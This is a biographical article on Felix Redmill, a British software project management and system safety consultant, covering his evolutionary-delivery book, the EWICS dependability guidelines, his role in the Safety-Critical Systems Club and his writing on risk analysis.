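# Felix Redmill: his career in software engineering and system safety

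## Education, engineering career and consultancy

Felix Redmill is a British-based engineer and consultant who works on software project management and the safety of computer-controlled systems. He spent more than 20 years in industry, first writing software and later managing programmers, and became an independent consultant around 1990. He is known in system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents involving technical systems, largely for work he did for other engineers. He edited two volumes of European guidelines on dependable computers, and from 1991 he helped found and run the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network. He also wrote about risk.

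A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's examples include air traffic control, railway signalling, nuclear power stations, medical equipment and automatic car braking. An automatic braking system monitors the road with cameras or radar and applies the brakes if the driver reacts too late. It can fail by not braking for a pedestrian, or by braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

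Dependability is a wider idea, meaning the extent to which people can justifiably rely on a system. It covers reliability (the brakes work correctly over a long period), availability (the system is ready when the driver needs it), safety (it does not hurt anyone) and security (an outsider cannot tamper with it). These properties can conflict. If the car's computer switches off automatic braking whenever a sensor reading is even slightly doubtful, the car will seldom brake by mistake, but automatic braking will often be unavailable when a pedestrian steps out.

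Risk, in safety engineering, combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. Suppose a fault makes a car's braking system miss an obstacle once in every 10,000 years of use. A single owner could reasonably ignore that, but across a million cars the fault appears about 100 times a year. The size of the risk then depends on whether the usual result is a dented bumper in a car park or a death on a main road. Engineers can reduce the likelihood with a second sensor, or the severity with a lower speed limit. McDermid (2022), in *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable*, describes death and injury as the main concern of safety work, though the club's own description of these systems includes property as well as life.

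### Education and years in industry

Redmill was born in St Kitts and took degrees in electrical engineering and computation from London University and the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST). These details come from the biographical note in the 2015 edition of his book *Software Projects*, which John Wiley first published in 1997. The note gives no dates for the degrees and does not match them to the universities. UMIST had a Department of Computation, so he most likely studied electrical engineering in London and computing in Manchester.

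Much of the public record of Redmill's career consists of short author notes printed with his own work, which he presumably wrote or approved. These notes leave out most of the details that an employer's record would supply. They are good evidence for the order of his jobs, but much weaker evidence for when and where he did them.

Redmill started as a programmer and became, in turn, a systems analyst, a development manager, a project manager and a system strategist. A systems analyst works out what users need from a future system and turns it into something programmers can build, and a development manager runs the team that builds it. A project manager also handles the budget, the timetable and the customer, while a strategist works at an earlier stage, on which systems an organisation ought to have. Each step took him further from the code and closer to the decisions that determine whether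 people will want the software. Strategy remained a theme for him, and in the preface to *Software Projects* he calls it an often neglected subject that is critically important to projects.

If Redmill entered industry in the late 1960s, as the dates below suggest, he learned to program on computers with very little memory by today's standards. Martyn Thomas, the software engineer who wrote the foreword to Redmill's book, recalls a large IBM mainframe of 1969 with 512 kilobytes of main memory and less than 100 megabytes of disk. The one at University College London served several thousand people, who punched their programs into cards.

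In his history of those years, which he labels a personal view, Redmill recalls that programmers in the 1960s called their work an art, wanted the standing of scientists, and promised that programs would soon be free of bugs. Languages and debugging did improve, but memory also became cheaper, programs grew longer and more complex to fill it, and the density of bugs stayed about the same.

The next promise was "software engineering", a term that a NATO conference at Garmisch in Germany had adopted in 1968. Redmill thinks most programmers began calling themselves engineers without adopting the discipline, while their managers, who were not always sure what engineering involved either, expected improvement to follow. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, meant to automate parts of the development process, arrived in the 1980s. He says some were useful, such as those for configuration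 management, which keep track of the versions of a program's parts. But he complains that some people bought a tool for a task without understanding the method built into it. If the task differed a little from the one the tool was designed for, the tool might not work at all. He considers that the better outcome, because users who did get it to work took longer over the job and introduced errors.

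Redmill concludes from this history that engineering means applying techniques in a controlled way to get the desired results within agreed constraints. A large part of it is therefore management: settling who is responsible for what, working to procedures and coordinating teams. This is a manager's history, written in the mid-1990s after he had spent years in management, and a programmer of the same generation might well tell it differently. His view of engineering does explain why, with two technical degrees, he made project management one of his two specialities.

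The best-documented part of his time in industry is the mid-to-late 1980s, when he was a development manager. He and his team adopted evolutionary delivery, handing over a system in a series of planned versions instead of all at once at the end, and *Software Projects* grew out of that experience. In the foreword, Thomas says that Redmill led teams that built systems for customers with challenging requirements, and that he monitored projects run by other people. This account comes from a fellow professional and supports the outline in the author note, though forewords are usually friendly.

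Redmill's author note does not name any firm he worked for. He dedicated the book "To all who worked with me in NIS". The initials appear to stand for a department or a company, but the note does not expand them.

His other writing points towards telecommunications. *SPC digital telephone exchanges* (Redmill and Valdar, 1990) is a reference work of nearly 500 pages in the telecommunications series of the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE), then one of Britain's main engineering bodies. SPC stands for stored programme control, in which a computer holds the rules for connecting callers as software. A telephone company can add a service such as call forwarding by loading a new program. In older exchanges the rules were built into the wiring of relays and switches, so a technician had to change the equipment to change them. A digital exchange also handles speech as numbers. It measures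 each voice signal thousands of times a second, and many conversations share one line by taking turns in very short time slots.

The revised edition, *Stored Programme Control Digital Telephone Exchanges*, has a new chapter on intelligent networks, in which central computers rather than individual exchanges decide how to route special calls, such as those to freephone numbers. Redmill returned to stored programme control in *Software Projects*, where his first example of software that was both huge and successful is the earliest such exchange, which opened in the United States in 1965.

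A book of that size implies close knowledge of the industry, but it does not establish whether he worked for a telephone company, or which one. The subject is close to his later field. An exchange has to run day and night for years, so its builders deal with reliability and availability every day, although its failure seldom puts a life at risk unless it blocks an emergency call.

### The move to consultancy

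According to his 2015 author note, Redmill had spent 25 years as a consultant and, before that, more than 20 years as an engineer and manager. These figures imply that he left industry in about 1990 and started his first job in the late 1960s, or around 1970 at the latest. Both figures are round, so either date could be off by a year or two.

His publications fit this estimate. The guidelines he edited for a committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems came out between 1988 and 1990 as *Dependability of critical computer systems*, with P. G. Bishop editing the third and last volume. If Redmill became a consultant in about 1990, he had started working on safety while he still had a job in industry, and continued that work as a consultant. The timing was good, because there was a new market for engineers who could help companies demonstrate that their systems were fit for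 safety-critical use. Thomas observed in 1996 that building a computer system fit for railway signalling or for protecting a nuclear reactor would have seemed heroic twenty years earlier, but that some companies could now do it routinely and could also demonstrate that they had done it, which was harder.

The consultancy covered two overlapping fields, project management and risk management for safety-critical systems. Teams on late projects are under pressure to cut testing, and a team that has lost track of which version of a program it is checking can say little about whether the finished product is safe. Redmill joined the two subjects in some of his later titles, including "Understanding the Risks Posed by Management", a 2006 symposium paper.

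He traded as Redmill Consultancy. Redmill and Anderson's *Improvements in System Safety*, a volume of papers from the SCSC's annual symposium, identifies the club's co-ordinator as "Felix Redmill of Redmill Consultancy" and places its secretariat at Newcastle University. The 2009 volume, *Safety Critical Systems Problems Process and Practice*, lists him under the same business name, by then as newsletter editor. So he seems to have worked for the club from his own firm rather than as university staff. His author notes do not list the consultancy's clients, and his work for them and its results are largely undocumented.

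In 2015 Redmill was offering short courses in project management, risk-based testing and requirements engineering. Requirements engineering means finding out what a system has to do before design begins, and writing it down precisely enough to build from and check against. Redmill had argued for it in *Software Projects* by asking, "what good is the bug-free program if it is the wrong program?" In risk-based testing, the tester estimates which parts of a program are most likely to fail and which failures would do most harm, and spends the available time on those, because nobody can test a large program completely.

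The courses match what he was publishing. *Felix Redmill*, an entry in an online index of computer scientists, lists ten items from 1993 to 2009, all within his consultancy years, including journal articles on risk-based testing in 2004 and 2005. The index omits both *Software Projects* and the telephone exchange book, and includes none of his work on telecommunications.

### Professional standing and later years

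The download page for *Software Projects* lists Redmill as CEng, FIET and FBCS. CEng stands for Chartered Engineer, a title that British engineers may use only after a professional institution has assessed their education and experience. FIET and FBCS mean that he is a Fellow, a senior grade of member, of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the successor to the IEE, and of the British Computer Society (BCS). The fellowships match the degrees in electrical engineering and computing with which he began his career. The BCS and the IEE also supported the Safety-Critical Systems Club when it began in 1991.

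Redmill organised the club's events until 2007 and was still editing its newsletter in 2015. His book *Software Projects* had been out of print for some years, but people kept asking him for copies, so he prepared an electronic edition with a new preface, dated May 2014. He recovered the text from the original files, removed stray characters and reset it. He made no significant changes because he believed the lessons still held and that users of newer development methods were overlooking them.

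By February 2022 he was no longer active in the club. Tom Anderson and Joan Atkinson, who had run it with him from Newcastle, wrote in that month's newsletter that the club had drawn on his knowledge, experience and contacts for 25 years.

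## Managing software projects by evolutionary delivery

Redmill's book *Software Projects: Evolutionary vs. Big-bang Delivery* explains why his team gave up big-bang delivery, in which users receive the whole system at once at the end of the project. In evolutionary delivery, each planned version may change earlier features as well as add new ones. The first part of the book describes the ways projects fail, and the second sets out the procedures his team arrived at afterwards.

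### Failures under big-bang delivery

For his first project as a development manager, Redmill estimated that about five people would need two years and £1 million. The director who had to approve the project halved both the time and the money. Redmill later learned that this director always did so because he did not trust his staff to give honest estimates. By then only eight months remained. As usual, the team made its plan by dividing the available time among the stages of the project, a practice Redmill calls backward estimation. At the deadline the team was still designing the system, and the project manager, afraid to tell the director the whole truth, postponed the date by only six months. They re-planned several times, and each time the developers took the blame.

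On the next project the director halved the figures again. This time Redmill wrote to him that the terms were impossible. He offered to finish sooner if he got more staff, or if the director chose which of the team's other projects could be late. The director did neither and accepted the original estimate.

Other failures came from loose control of changes. On one contract, users telephoned any of three helpful developers whenever they wanted something different. The project cost twice the contract price, and the users had kept no reliable record of their requests. In his own department, Redmill found that users and programmers were arguing over whether finished systems were what the users had ordered, and that there were no specifications to check.

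He also once counted the promises people made to him in a month. They met five of 24 deadlines, and in two other cases someone phoned beforehand to warn him. The sample is tiny, and he says he did no other study of this kind.

Most of these failures could happen under any method, but only big-bang delivery prevents users from trying the system until it is finished, and by then their needs have changed. Redmill compares it to a tailor who measures a ten-year-old boy and takes two years to make the suit.

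### The waterfall model

Big-bang projects usually followed the waterfall model, in which a team specifies, designs, programs, integrates and tests the system, finishing each stage before starting the next. By the mid-1980s a number of writers had published papers blaming this model for the failure of software projects. Redmill thought the model was "a scapegoat". A director who halves every estimate will wreck a project whichever model the team follows.

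Redmill accepted that the waterfall model has two faults. It assumes that someone can write a specification at the start that is correct and will stay correct, and it leads to a single delivery at the end. But a team doesn't have to apply the model to a whole project. Each delivery in an evolutionary project is a small project of its own, which the team still has to specify, design and program in that order. So Redmill kept the waterfall model for single deliveries. For the project as a whole he preferred Barry Boehm's spiral model, in which the team stops at the end of every loop to review its direction and the risks ahead. He would still use the waterfall model for an entire project if the project was likely to take less than a year and had a good specification, low risk and customers who took part, because the model would probably be cheaper and quicker.

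This defence seems right but too lenient on the model, because a long wait before the only delivery also gives bad management more time to stay hidden. Redmill is also too hard on the critics when he says that nobody had tested their alternatives. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003), a history in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, traces the practice back decades and finds many examples in the 1970s and 1980s.

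### The first attempt and Tom Gilb

Redmill's team was already wondering when to try an evolutionary method, and two large projects forced the decision. The business wanted both systems in two years, but feasibility studies suggested about five. After more than a year on specifications and early design, the team had nine months left and decided to deliver part of each system first. The first limited version went into service two and a half years after the start, six months late, but some people in the business still considered it a success.

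Redmill thanks Tom Gilb, a prolific writer on project management, for "many helpful conversations and arguments" in those early days. He does not say which of his ideas came from Gilb or what they argued about. They seem to differ over pace. In *Decomposition of Software Development Projects*, Gilb describes evolutionary management as a series of early, frequent and short steps, each meant to give the people involved something of real value. Redmill also wanted every delivery to be useful, but he thought the suggestion of a delivery every week was glib.

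### People and committees

A large system often serves several departments whose managers want different things from it. Redmill therefore begins with a customer council of all the senior managers with responsibility for the system. They agree on common objectives, arrange for users to take part, and elect a customer representative from among themselves.

The customer representative sits on the project board with the project manager, the development manager and a strategic representative, whose job is to know where the whole business is heading. The board decides whether the project should continue, change direction or stop. If a large project is going well, the board may meet only every two or three months. Redmill objects to members who send substitutes, because a substitute without authority has to check with someone else before agreeing to anything.

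The coordination team handles the weekly work. It consists of an assistant to the project manager, a user coordinator from the customer's side and someone from the development team. They compare progress with the plan and try to settle problems themselves, and the project manager steps in if they run out of time. The user coordinator also sees the quality of the work directly. Redmill admits that many suppliers dislike this, but he thinks they benefit from having to tidy up before the customer looks.

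He added the strategic representative because of an earlier project in which new users kept bringing new requirements, even late in development. He had no grounds for refusing these requirements because nobody had defined the system's purpose. Evolutionary delivery encourages users to ask for changes, so that definition is even more necessary.

### Planning the first delivery

Customers who know that more versions are coming tend to specify only the first one. Redmill believes this saves work at first but creates more later. Without a full specification, the designers cannot settle the architecture (the system's main parts and how they connect). A database designed around some of the data may become slow when the rest is added. The architecture also shows which functions depend on others, and delivering a function in March is pointless if it relies on one due in June.

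The developers then work out how long they need to install the hardware and the basic software. If that takes six months and the customer wants a delivery after seven, they have one month to build and test the functions the users asked for. Redmill advises them to tell the customer this. The customer ranks the functions, the developers estimate the effort for each, and together they choose a set that fits the time available. They may include a minor function because it is quick to build and people can use it immediately.

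He thinks users can reasonably expect a first delivery after six to nine months. It may contain less than a tenth of the final software, but it has to work and arrive on time. Developers who disappoint users at this point may need several good deliveries to win them back.

An evolutionary project also needs a second machine, which it has to budget for from the start. Big-bang teams can often develop a system on the machine that its users will later receive, but in an evolutionary project the users take over that machine at the first delivery, when the developers still have most of the software to write. Redmill wants the second machine to match the first so that software moves across without trouble.

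### The software library and its five levels

After the first delivery, the team has one version in use and two or three others in preparation. A programmer can easily correct a fault in one version and leave it in the next. To prevent this, Redmill adapted a commercial configuration management system into a software library with five levels. Programmers did their first tests outside the library, and the software then moved up one level at a time.

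| Level | What happens there | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| T (Test) | The team tests separate pieces of software | Leader of the design and coding team |
| I (Integration) | The team joins the pieces together and tests them at each step | Leader of the design and coding team |
| S (System) | Testers check the whole system against what the customer specified | Leader of the system test team |
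| U (User) | The customer can try the new version before it goes into service | Leader of the system test team |
| L (Live) | The support team prepares the delivery and keeps an exact copy of the system in use, for tracing faults | Leader of the support team |

Software could not skip a level or move back down. Before each move, the manager of the lower level listed every unit with its version number and guaranteed that each one had passed its tests. The manager above checked the list against the delivery plan and signed for it. A programmer who wanted to change a unit first placed a hold on it, so that two people could not overwrite each other's work by changing it at once.

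To save storage space, the library kept the original of each unit and a record of later changes. The team therefore had to rebuild the system after testing it at the S level, and the rebuilt system might differ slightly from the one that had passed. The developers wrote a small program to compare the two and print any differences. On one project, which grew to almost a million lines of code, preparing a delivery at the L level took one to two weeks.

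### One request for change

At first the team accepted change requests directly from users and received far too many. When the developers began to choose among them, users resented the refusals, and choosing took a lot of time. Redmill moved the decision to the customer's side and set up a formal procedure for making it.

One request he mentions is to combine the information from two screens on one. The user writes down the change, the reason for it, its benefits and when it is needed. The user's manager then considers whether the change would improve the work or only make it a little more convenient. If the request passes, the user coordinator numbers it, combines it with any similar requests and checks whether it makes an earlier requirement unnecessary.

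The strategic representative next considers whether the proposed change lies within the system's purpose. This person may know little about screens and does not have to judge whether the idea is good. Redmill worries that hundreds of reasonable small changes could turn a system the business needs into one that only suits its present users.

After this check the user coordinator writes a proper specification, and the user who made the request confirms that it still matches what they meant. Several people then inspect the specification, including a designer who will work from it. Redmill justifies these steps with a "ten-to-one rule", under which a mistake that costs £1 to correct in the specification costs £10 in design, £100 in programming and £1,000 once the system is in use. He gives no data for this, and says elsewhere that the true multiple might be five or twelve.

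The developers now carry out a feasibility study. They estimate the staff time and cost, and look for side effects, such as slower responses in other functions. The customer representative can still turn the request down. An approved request joins the list of work waiting for a place in a delivery.

The project board goes through that list soon after every delivery. Suppose the fifth version has just gone out. The sixth is nearly complete, so the board changes it only for very urgent business needs. It settles the contents of the seventh, reviews the plan for the eighth and sketches the ninth. The new screen ranks too low for the seventh version, but that version already includes an important change to the same piece of software. Making both changes together would halve the effort for the screen, so the board includes it and postpones something that ranked above it. Redmill works through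 a very similar exchange in his chapter on priorities.

With a delivery every three months, the user waits almost six months after the meeting for the new screen, which is a long time for a change of layout. Redmill found that users were more patient once the developers had told them how many requests there were and how the board chose among them.

### Costs and remaining problems

A project manager promises to deliver on time, within budget and to specification. Redmill says evolutionary delivery by its nature helps only with the specification, and takes more time and money to do so. If nobody limits the changes, the project could go on indefinitely. He therefore wants senior managers to treat writing the specification as a small project with its own budget, and to approve the rest only when they have estimates based on the specification. The budget should include an allowance for changes,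 and the project needs its own criteria for deciding when to stop.

Testing takes more work with each delivery, because each new version includes everything delivered before. After a few deliveries, a thorough test may take several weeks or even months. Redmill would let the customer of an ordinary system agree to tests of only the new and altered parts, but for a critical system the team may have to test everything again. Users are also reluctant to give up a working system while its replacement is tested, and testing on the development machine instead gives less confidence. Redmill has no neat answer to this problem and leaves the customer and the developers to negotiate.

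Redmill also had to redefine maintenance, because software companies usually applied the word to all work after delivery, which in an evolutionary project would cover most of the development. He limited it to correcting software that did not meet its specification. He advised developers to record separately the hours they spent on the original specification, on changes and on corrections. Otherwise senior managers, who still thought in terms of the first budget and completion date, would see only an overrun.

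Users may think of the first version as the system and later ones as adjustments that they need not examine closely. Redmill's remedy is an acceptance test for every delivery, with a measurable standard written into each request for change.

### How far one manager's account can go

Redmill's account is good evidence that a team ran large projects by evolutionary delivery and encountered the problems he lists. He describes the procedures in detail and is frank about his own mistakes. He recalls announcing that users must write their own specifications, which annoyed both the users and his staff.

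Redmill's account is much weaker evidence that evolutionary delivery worked better than a well-run big-bang project would have done. He gives the date of the first delivery for the two large systems, but no final cost or completion date, and he has no similar project to compare them with. His team had also been improving its specifications, document inspections and relations with customers over the same years. Some of the benefit probably came from those improvements, which would fit his belief that management matters more than the choice of model. He reports that the users were happy, but he supplied their system himself. He also gives the time remaining on his first project as eight months in one passage and twenty in another, perhaps because he was relying on memory.

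### Comparison with Agile

Agile methods, named after a manifesto of 2001, share the book's main idea of giving users working software early and revising the plan in response to their reactions. In *C for OSs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Hills (2019) pointed out that Redmill had worked this way before Agile came into use. Hills wrote from an address at Phaedrus Systems, the company behind the 2015 edition, so he had an interest in the book. He is right about the dates, though Redmill's team was not the first to deliver software in stages.

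Agile teams usually work in cycles of a few weeks and work out much of the detail just before they build it. Redmill wanted a full specification and an architecture before any programming, written approval for every change, and about three months between deliveries. His main reason for the slower pace was that testing takes time. If a new version takes three weeks to test, a team can't deliver one every week. That argument is weaker now for teams whose automated tests can run overnight.

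It holds up better for safety-critical systems, where people also have to examine the evidence that the software is safe. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University, in the message Hills was replying to, argued that such a system needs documents showing where its requirements came from and how the developers derived the software from them, step by step. He wrote that agile processes do not produce these documents, and that a team that has to write them anyway might as well use them to guide the work. Redmill's procedure would supply only part of this record. Every change has its own specification with links to the original, but Ladkin wanted the developers to derive the software by formal refinement, and Redmill says that his formal specifications need no mathematical language.

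The publisher promotes Redmill's book on its download page with comments from Martyn Thomas, Roderick Chapman, Les Hatton and Gilb. Thomas had written the foreword to the first edition, and Hatton had reviewed the draft. Thomas's warning that experienced readers "will not agree with every opinion" comes from that 1996 foreword, so it cannot be about Agile. Hatton calls the book as relevant as ever but names no newer method. Only Chapman relates it to Agile, recommending the chapters on planning, preparation and business strategy to anyone considering a more Agile approach. Those are the parts of Redmill's method that an Agile team would be most tempted to skip.

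## The dependability guidelines and the Safety-Critical Systems Club

While Redmill's team was learning to deliver software in versions, he was editing safety guidelines for EWICS TC7, the technical committee on reliability, safety and security of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems. The committee's members were technical experts from all over Europe, and the Commission of the European Communities had sponsored it since 1978. Three years after the first book of guidelines appeared, he helped start Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, where people working on the same problems could meet.

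### The EWICS guidelines

Redmill's *Dependability of critical computer systems 1* (1988) has 292 pages and contains the committee's first six guidelines. His second volume of about the same length followed in 1989. He had therefore moved into safety by 1988, about two years before he became a consultant, and probably earlier, since a book of committee guidelines takes time to prepare.

Redmill edited the guidelines. He thanks four colleagues, including Bishop, the editor of the third volume, for helping with the editing, and six others for reviewing chapters and providing extra material. A publisher in Cologne had brought out an earlier book by the committee, on software development and documentation, in 1985.

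In the foreword to the EWICS TC7 guidelines, M. Carpentier, the Commission's director general for telecommunications and information industries, wrote that they had already influenced international standards bodies. The Commission had sponsored the work, so he had a reason to praise it. If he was right, the influence began with the committee's own papers, before Redmill turned them into a book that any developer could buy.

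### Their influence on IEC 61508

Redmill's author note goes further and credits the guidelines with influencing IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The standard requires developers to analyse the hazards of the equipment they want to make safe, work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and give that function one of four safety integrity levels. They must then specify, build, test and maintain the system, using stricter methods at higher levels, and document each step.

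The standard came out in 1998. Selwood (2017), in *Twenty-Five Years of Safety*, describes it as the foundation for many industry-specific standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars.

The best independent evidence for Redmill's claim is in Part 7 of the standard, a catalogue of techniques with suggested reading. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) reproduces the 2000 edition. The catalogue refers readers to Redmill's first volume for both project management and statistical testing. In statistical testing, testers choose inputs in the proportions they expect in real use. For instance, if nine in ten calls through a telephone exchange are local, nine in ten test calls should be local.

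The entry on checklists cites Redmill's second volume. A safety checklist consists mostly of general questions, and the assessor has to decide what each one means for the system under review. Some won't apply, and the system may need others that nobody has written down. Under the standard, engineers should therefore record which questions they added or ignored and why, so that someone else could repeat the review and get the same result. The catalogue also cites the committee's 1985 book and Bishop's volume, the latter on formal methods, inspections and several kinds of testing.

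These citations show that the standard's drafters knew the guidelines and thought them worth reading, but not that they took any requirement from the guidelines. Part 7 is an overview, and its second edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), includes a warning that the references are basic ones or examples and may not represent the state of the art.

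Brazendale (1995) gives the standard a different origin. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and much fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. Readers' comments on the 1987 guidelines showed demand for a general standard, which led to the draft of IEC 61508. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) also includes a German draft standard of 1990 in the early guidance. Redmill's note is therefore fair if "influenced" means that the EWICS guidelines were one of several sources the drafters used. The HSE's guidelines are more likely to have started the process.

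The guidelines and the standard also share a weakness, the lack of evidence that following them produces better systems. At the club's 2017 symposium, Selwood heard one speaker call most standards an "unverified hypothesis" and another say that they record expert consensus but do not rest on evidence. A committee of experienced engineers may well give good advice, but somebody still has to compare systems built with and without it.

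### How the club began

The Safety-Critical Systems Club grew out of the Centre for Software Reliability (CSR). People from industry and universities formed the CSR as a national group in the early 1980s because they were worried about how often software failed. Bev Littlewood at City University in London and Tom Anderson at Newcastle University then each set up a research centre. The London centre concentrated on measuring software reliability, and the Newcastle centre on improving it.

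CSR had already run the Software Reliability and Metrics Club, which held its first meeting in London in October 1984 with more than 100 delegates, according to *View From The Desk*, Anderson and Atkinson's (2022) memoir of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The earlier club had a newsletter and a series of seminars, mostly lasting one day. The safety club later used the same format, so Redmill joined people who had several years' experience of running such a club.

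By the late 1980s, computers were controlling equipment in almost every industry. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) and the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, invited proposals for dealing with the added risks. CSR proposed a larger version of its existing club, focused on safety. The team finished the proposal in a rush. Robin Bloomfield drafted long sections, which Joan Atkinson, CSR's administrator at Newcastle, faxed to Anderson's hotel in the United States.

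CSR won a three-year contract after a competitive presentation. The contract formally went to the BCS, acting for itself and the IEE, but CSR received all the money and did all the work. The arrangement gave a small university team the backing of the two main professional bodies in computing and electrical engineering. The funding shrank over the three years, after which the club had to support itself.

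The club formally started on 1 May 1991 and held its first seminar on 11 July at UMIST in Manchester, where Redmill had studied. The organisers had planned to use a small room, but 256 people came, so they moved to the main auditorium. In 2022 this was still the club's highest attendance. That figure probably overstates the initial demand for a club, because the seminar was part of a DTI conference and some delegates would have been in the building anyway. But enough of them stayed interested for the club to become self-supporting in 1994, as the contract required.

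### Seminars, newsletter and symposium

According to its *About the Journal*, the Safety-Critical Systems Club aimed to raise awareness of safety issues and to help with the transfer of safety technology. Technology transfer here means getting a method into use outside the place where someone developed it. For example, a designer of railway signals may be able to use a technique that chemical engineers have relied on for years, but is unlikely to read their journals.

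The newsletter, *Safety Systems*, first appeared in September 1991 and came out three times a year. It carried news, opinion, letters, book reviews, and articles of up to about 2,500 words on current practice and standards. Articles of that length could introduce a technique but not explain it fully, while the seminars and symposium papers could go into more detail.

Between 1991 and the summer of 2016 the club held 86 seminars, 17 tutorials and 24 annual symposia, with an average attendance of 78. At first the organisers spread the events around the country. They stopped after meetings such as one in Scotland that drew 50 people, most of whom had travelled from England and complained a little. Towns just outside London, such as Woking and St Albans, were cheaper, but delegates had to travel into London and out again. The one-day events eventually moved to central London.

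The first symposium took place in Bristol from 9 to 11 February 1993, and the second in Birmingham a year later, according to the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Safety Critical Systems Club*. Until 2012, each symposium had a day of tutorials followed by two days of invited talks. The organisers began to select most talks from submitted abstracts only in 2013, so they invited the speakers throughout Redmill's time as event co-ordinator. This was a sensible way to hear from working engineers, who often have no reason to submit a paper. It also gave the organisers a great deal of control over which ideas the members heard.

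Springer, an academic publisher, published the papers from each symposium as a book until about 2013, when the club began to publish the books itself. One year the copies never reached the symposium hotel, the Belfry, and the team had to post them to delegates afterwards.

Money was a constant concern. The organisers could predict their costs but not their income. One-day events barely paid for themselves, so the club relied on the symposium, and on the companies that paid to exhibit there, for much of the rest of its income. Hotels charged per person but insisted on a minimum number, so a bad guess could be expensive. Redmill, Atkinson and Anderson each estimated the attendance and used the average.

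Subscriptions were the other source of income. In January 1995 the club had about 2,500 members, about 100 of whom belonged through their employers. Anderson and Atkinson encouraged employers to buy group membership, and by 2015 this covered more than 700 people. The number of other members had fallen to about 750. According to the memoir, many individuals had moved into the group packages, but this cannot explain why total membership fell by about two-fifths. Anderson and Atkinson give no other reason. Some people may have joined while government money was keeping the club going and left once it had to cover its own costs.

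These figures measure activity, and most come from the people who ran the club. They show that engineers kept paying to attend for 25 years, so the engineers probably learned something. Anderson and Atkinson do not try to establish whether any particular system became safer as a result, which would be much harder. They treat the club's survival as the most basic sign of its success.

### Redmill, Anderson and Atkinson

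Redmill was the club's first co-ordinator. Anderson and Atkinson praise his "single-minded pursuit" of the best possible programmes, presentations and newsletters. After he stopped running the events in 2007, Claire Jones, Chris Dale and Mike Parsons took over in turn.

Redmill most likely edited the newsletter until the May 2016 issue, for which he wrote a history of the club's first 25 years. That was the third and last issue of volume 25. The first issue of volume 26 did not appear until spring 2017, with Katrina Attwood as editor. So the change came at about the time Newcastle gave up the club.

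Redmill also edited the symposium proceedings with Anderson. Newcastle University's *Browsing publications by Felix Redmill* includes volumes they edited together for symposia from 1996 to 2008, the year after he stopped organising events. In February 1993, the month of the first symposium, they also published *Safety-critical Systems* (Redmill and Anderson, 1993), a separate 352-page collection of chapters on development methods, technologies and practical experience. The publisher calls it one of the first books on the subject. A reviewer in the *Computing and Control Engineering Journal* especially recommended John McDermid's overview and thought the collection would be useful to newcomers to the profession.

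He also wrote about the club for outsiders. In 1999 he and Anderson published "Software Safety - An Insider's View of the Safety-Critical Systems Club". In October 2002 he contributed an eight-page paper, "A Community Club on Safety-Critical Systems", to a workshop in Adelaide for Australian engineers with industrial experience of such systems. Lindsay (2003) published it with the other workshop papers in *Safety Critical Systems and Software 2002*.

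Redmill does not seem to have held a formal post at CSR. The Newcastle index lists him under "Newcastle Authors" but gives him no title, while it lists Anderson as an emeritus professor. An entry there shows only that the university recorded his publications, which it might do for any close collaborator, including one who worked from his own firm.

Anderson directed the club from 1991 to 2016. For much of that time he was also head of computing science at Newcastle, from 1992 to 1997, and then a dean. Atkinson, who had joined CSR in 1985, handled all the administration, including booking venues, taking payments, preparing badges and dealing with hotels. Over her career at CSR she organised 256 events lasting a total of 422 days, including those of the older software club.

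The division of work helps explain what Redmill could achieve from outside the university. He knew people in industry and could concentrate on finding speakers and articles, while Atkinson made sure the speakers had a room and Anderson provided an academic base. The memoir describes the three as working closely together, so the club's record cannot be credited to Redmill alone.

### The club after Newcastle

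Anderson and Atkinson handed the club over to the University of York in August 2016, and both retired that year. Tim Kelly, a professor at York, took charge, with Alex King as business manager and Parsons organising events. Kelly left the university in 2019 after being ordained in the Church of England, and Parsons became the club's leader.

In December 2020, after almost 30 years at two universities, the Safety-Critical Systems Club gained its own legal identity as a community interest company. This type of British company exists to benefit a community rather than private shareholders, and the club defines its community as safety practitioners in all sectors and organisations. A legal "asset lock" requires the club to use its assets only for that community's benefit, and it must report to a regulator every year.

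The club's early seminars and newsletters had mainly passed on what other people had written, but by 2017 its working groups were writing guidance on subjects such as the safety of data and of autonomous systems. The club later added a peer-reviewed journal for papers too long for the newsletter. At the end of 2021 Anderson and Atkinson put its "membership connections" at well over 4,000, a looser measure than the paid memberships they had counted for 2015.

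Hampton (2026), in *SSS'26 Event Report*, counted almost 200 people at the February 2026 symposium in York, close to the record of 213 set in 2001. The talks covered subjects including drones, ships' control systems and the reliability of computer evidence in court, and 19 groups and individuals presented posters. Anderson interviewed Kelly on stage and sang a Newcastle folk song after dinner, with Peter Ladkin on the flute.

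The newsletter Redmill edited is now free to everyone and reached its 34th volume in 2026. The Safety-Critical Systems Club scheduled a seminar for 3 December 2026 on new techniques for identifying hazards, and will hold its 35th symposium in Bristol in February 2027.

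## His writing on risk, hazard analysis and testing

While Redmill was running the club's events, he also wrote about a problem with most of the techniques its speakers discussed: the results depend on who uses them. In 2002 he published a series of articles about this in the *Engineering Management Journal*. In the first, *Risk analysis* (Redmill, 2002), he set out to show how subjective risk analysis is, but not to discredit it. He thought the need for thought and judgement was one of its main benefits, and that analysts should not simply apply a set of rules. But he wanted them to notice where their judgement was arbitrary, recognise their assumptions and consider how much confidence their results deserved.

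Redmill divides risk analysis into four stages: defining the scope, identifying the hazards, estimating the likelihood and consequences of each one, and deciding whether the resulting risks are tolerable. Even the first stage requires judgement, because the analysts have to decide where the system ends. In the symposium paper *Professional Issues in System Safety Engineering* (2009), John McDermid, Martyn Thomas and Redmill count pilots as part of an aircraft system. If analysts leave pilots out, it is too easy to blame an accident on human error without asking whether the design made the error more likely.

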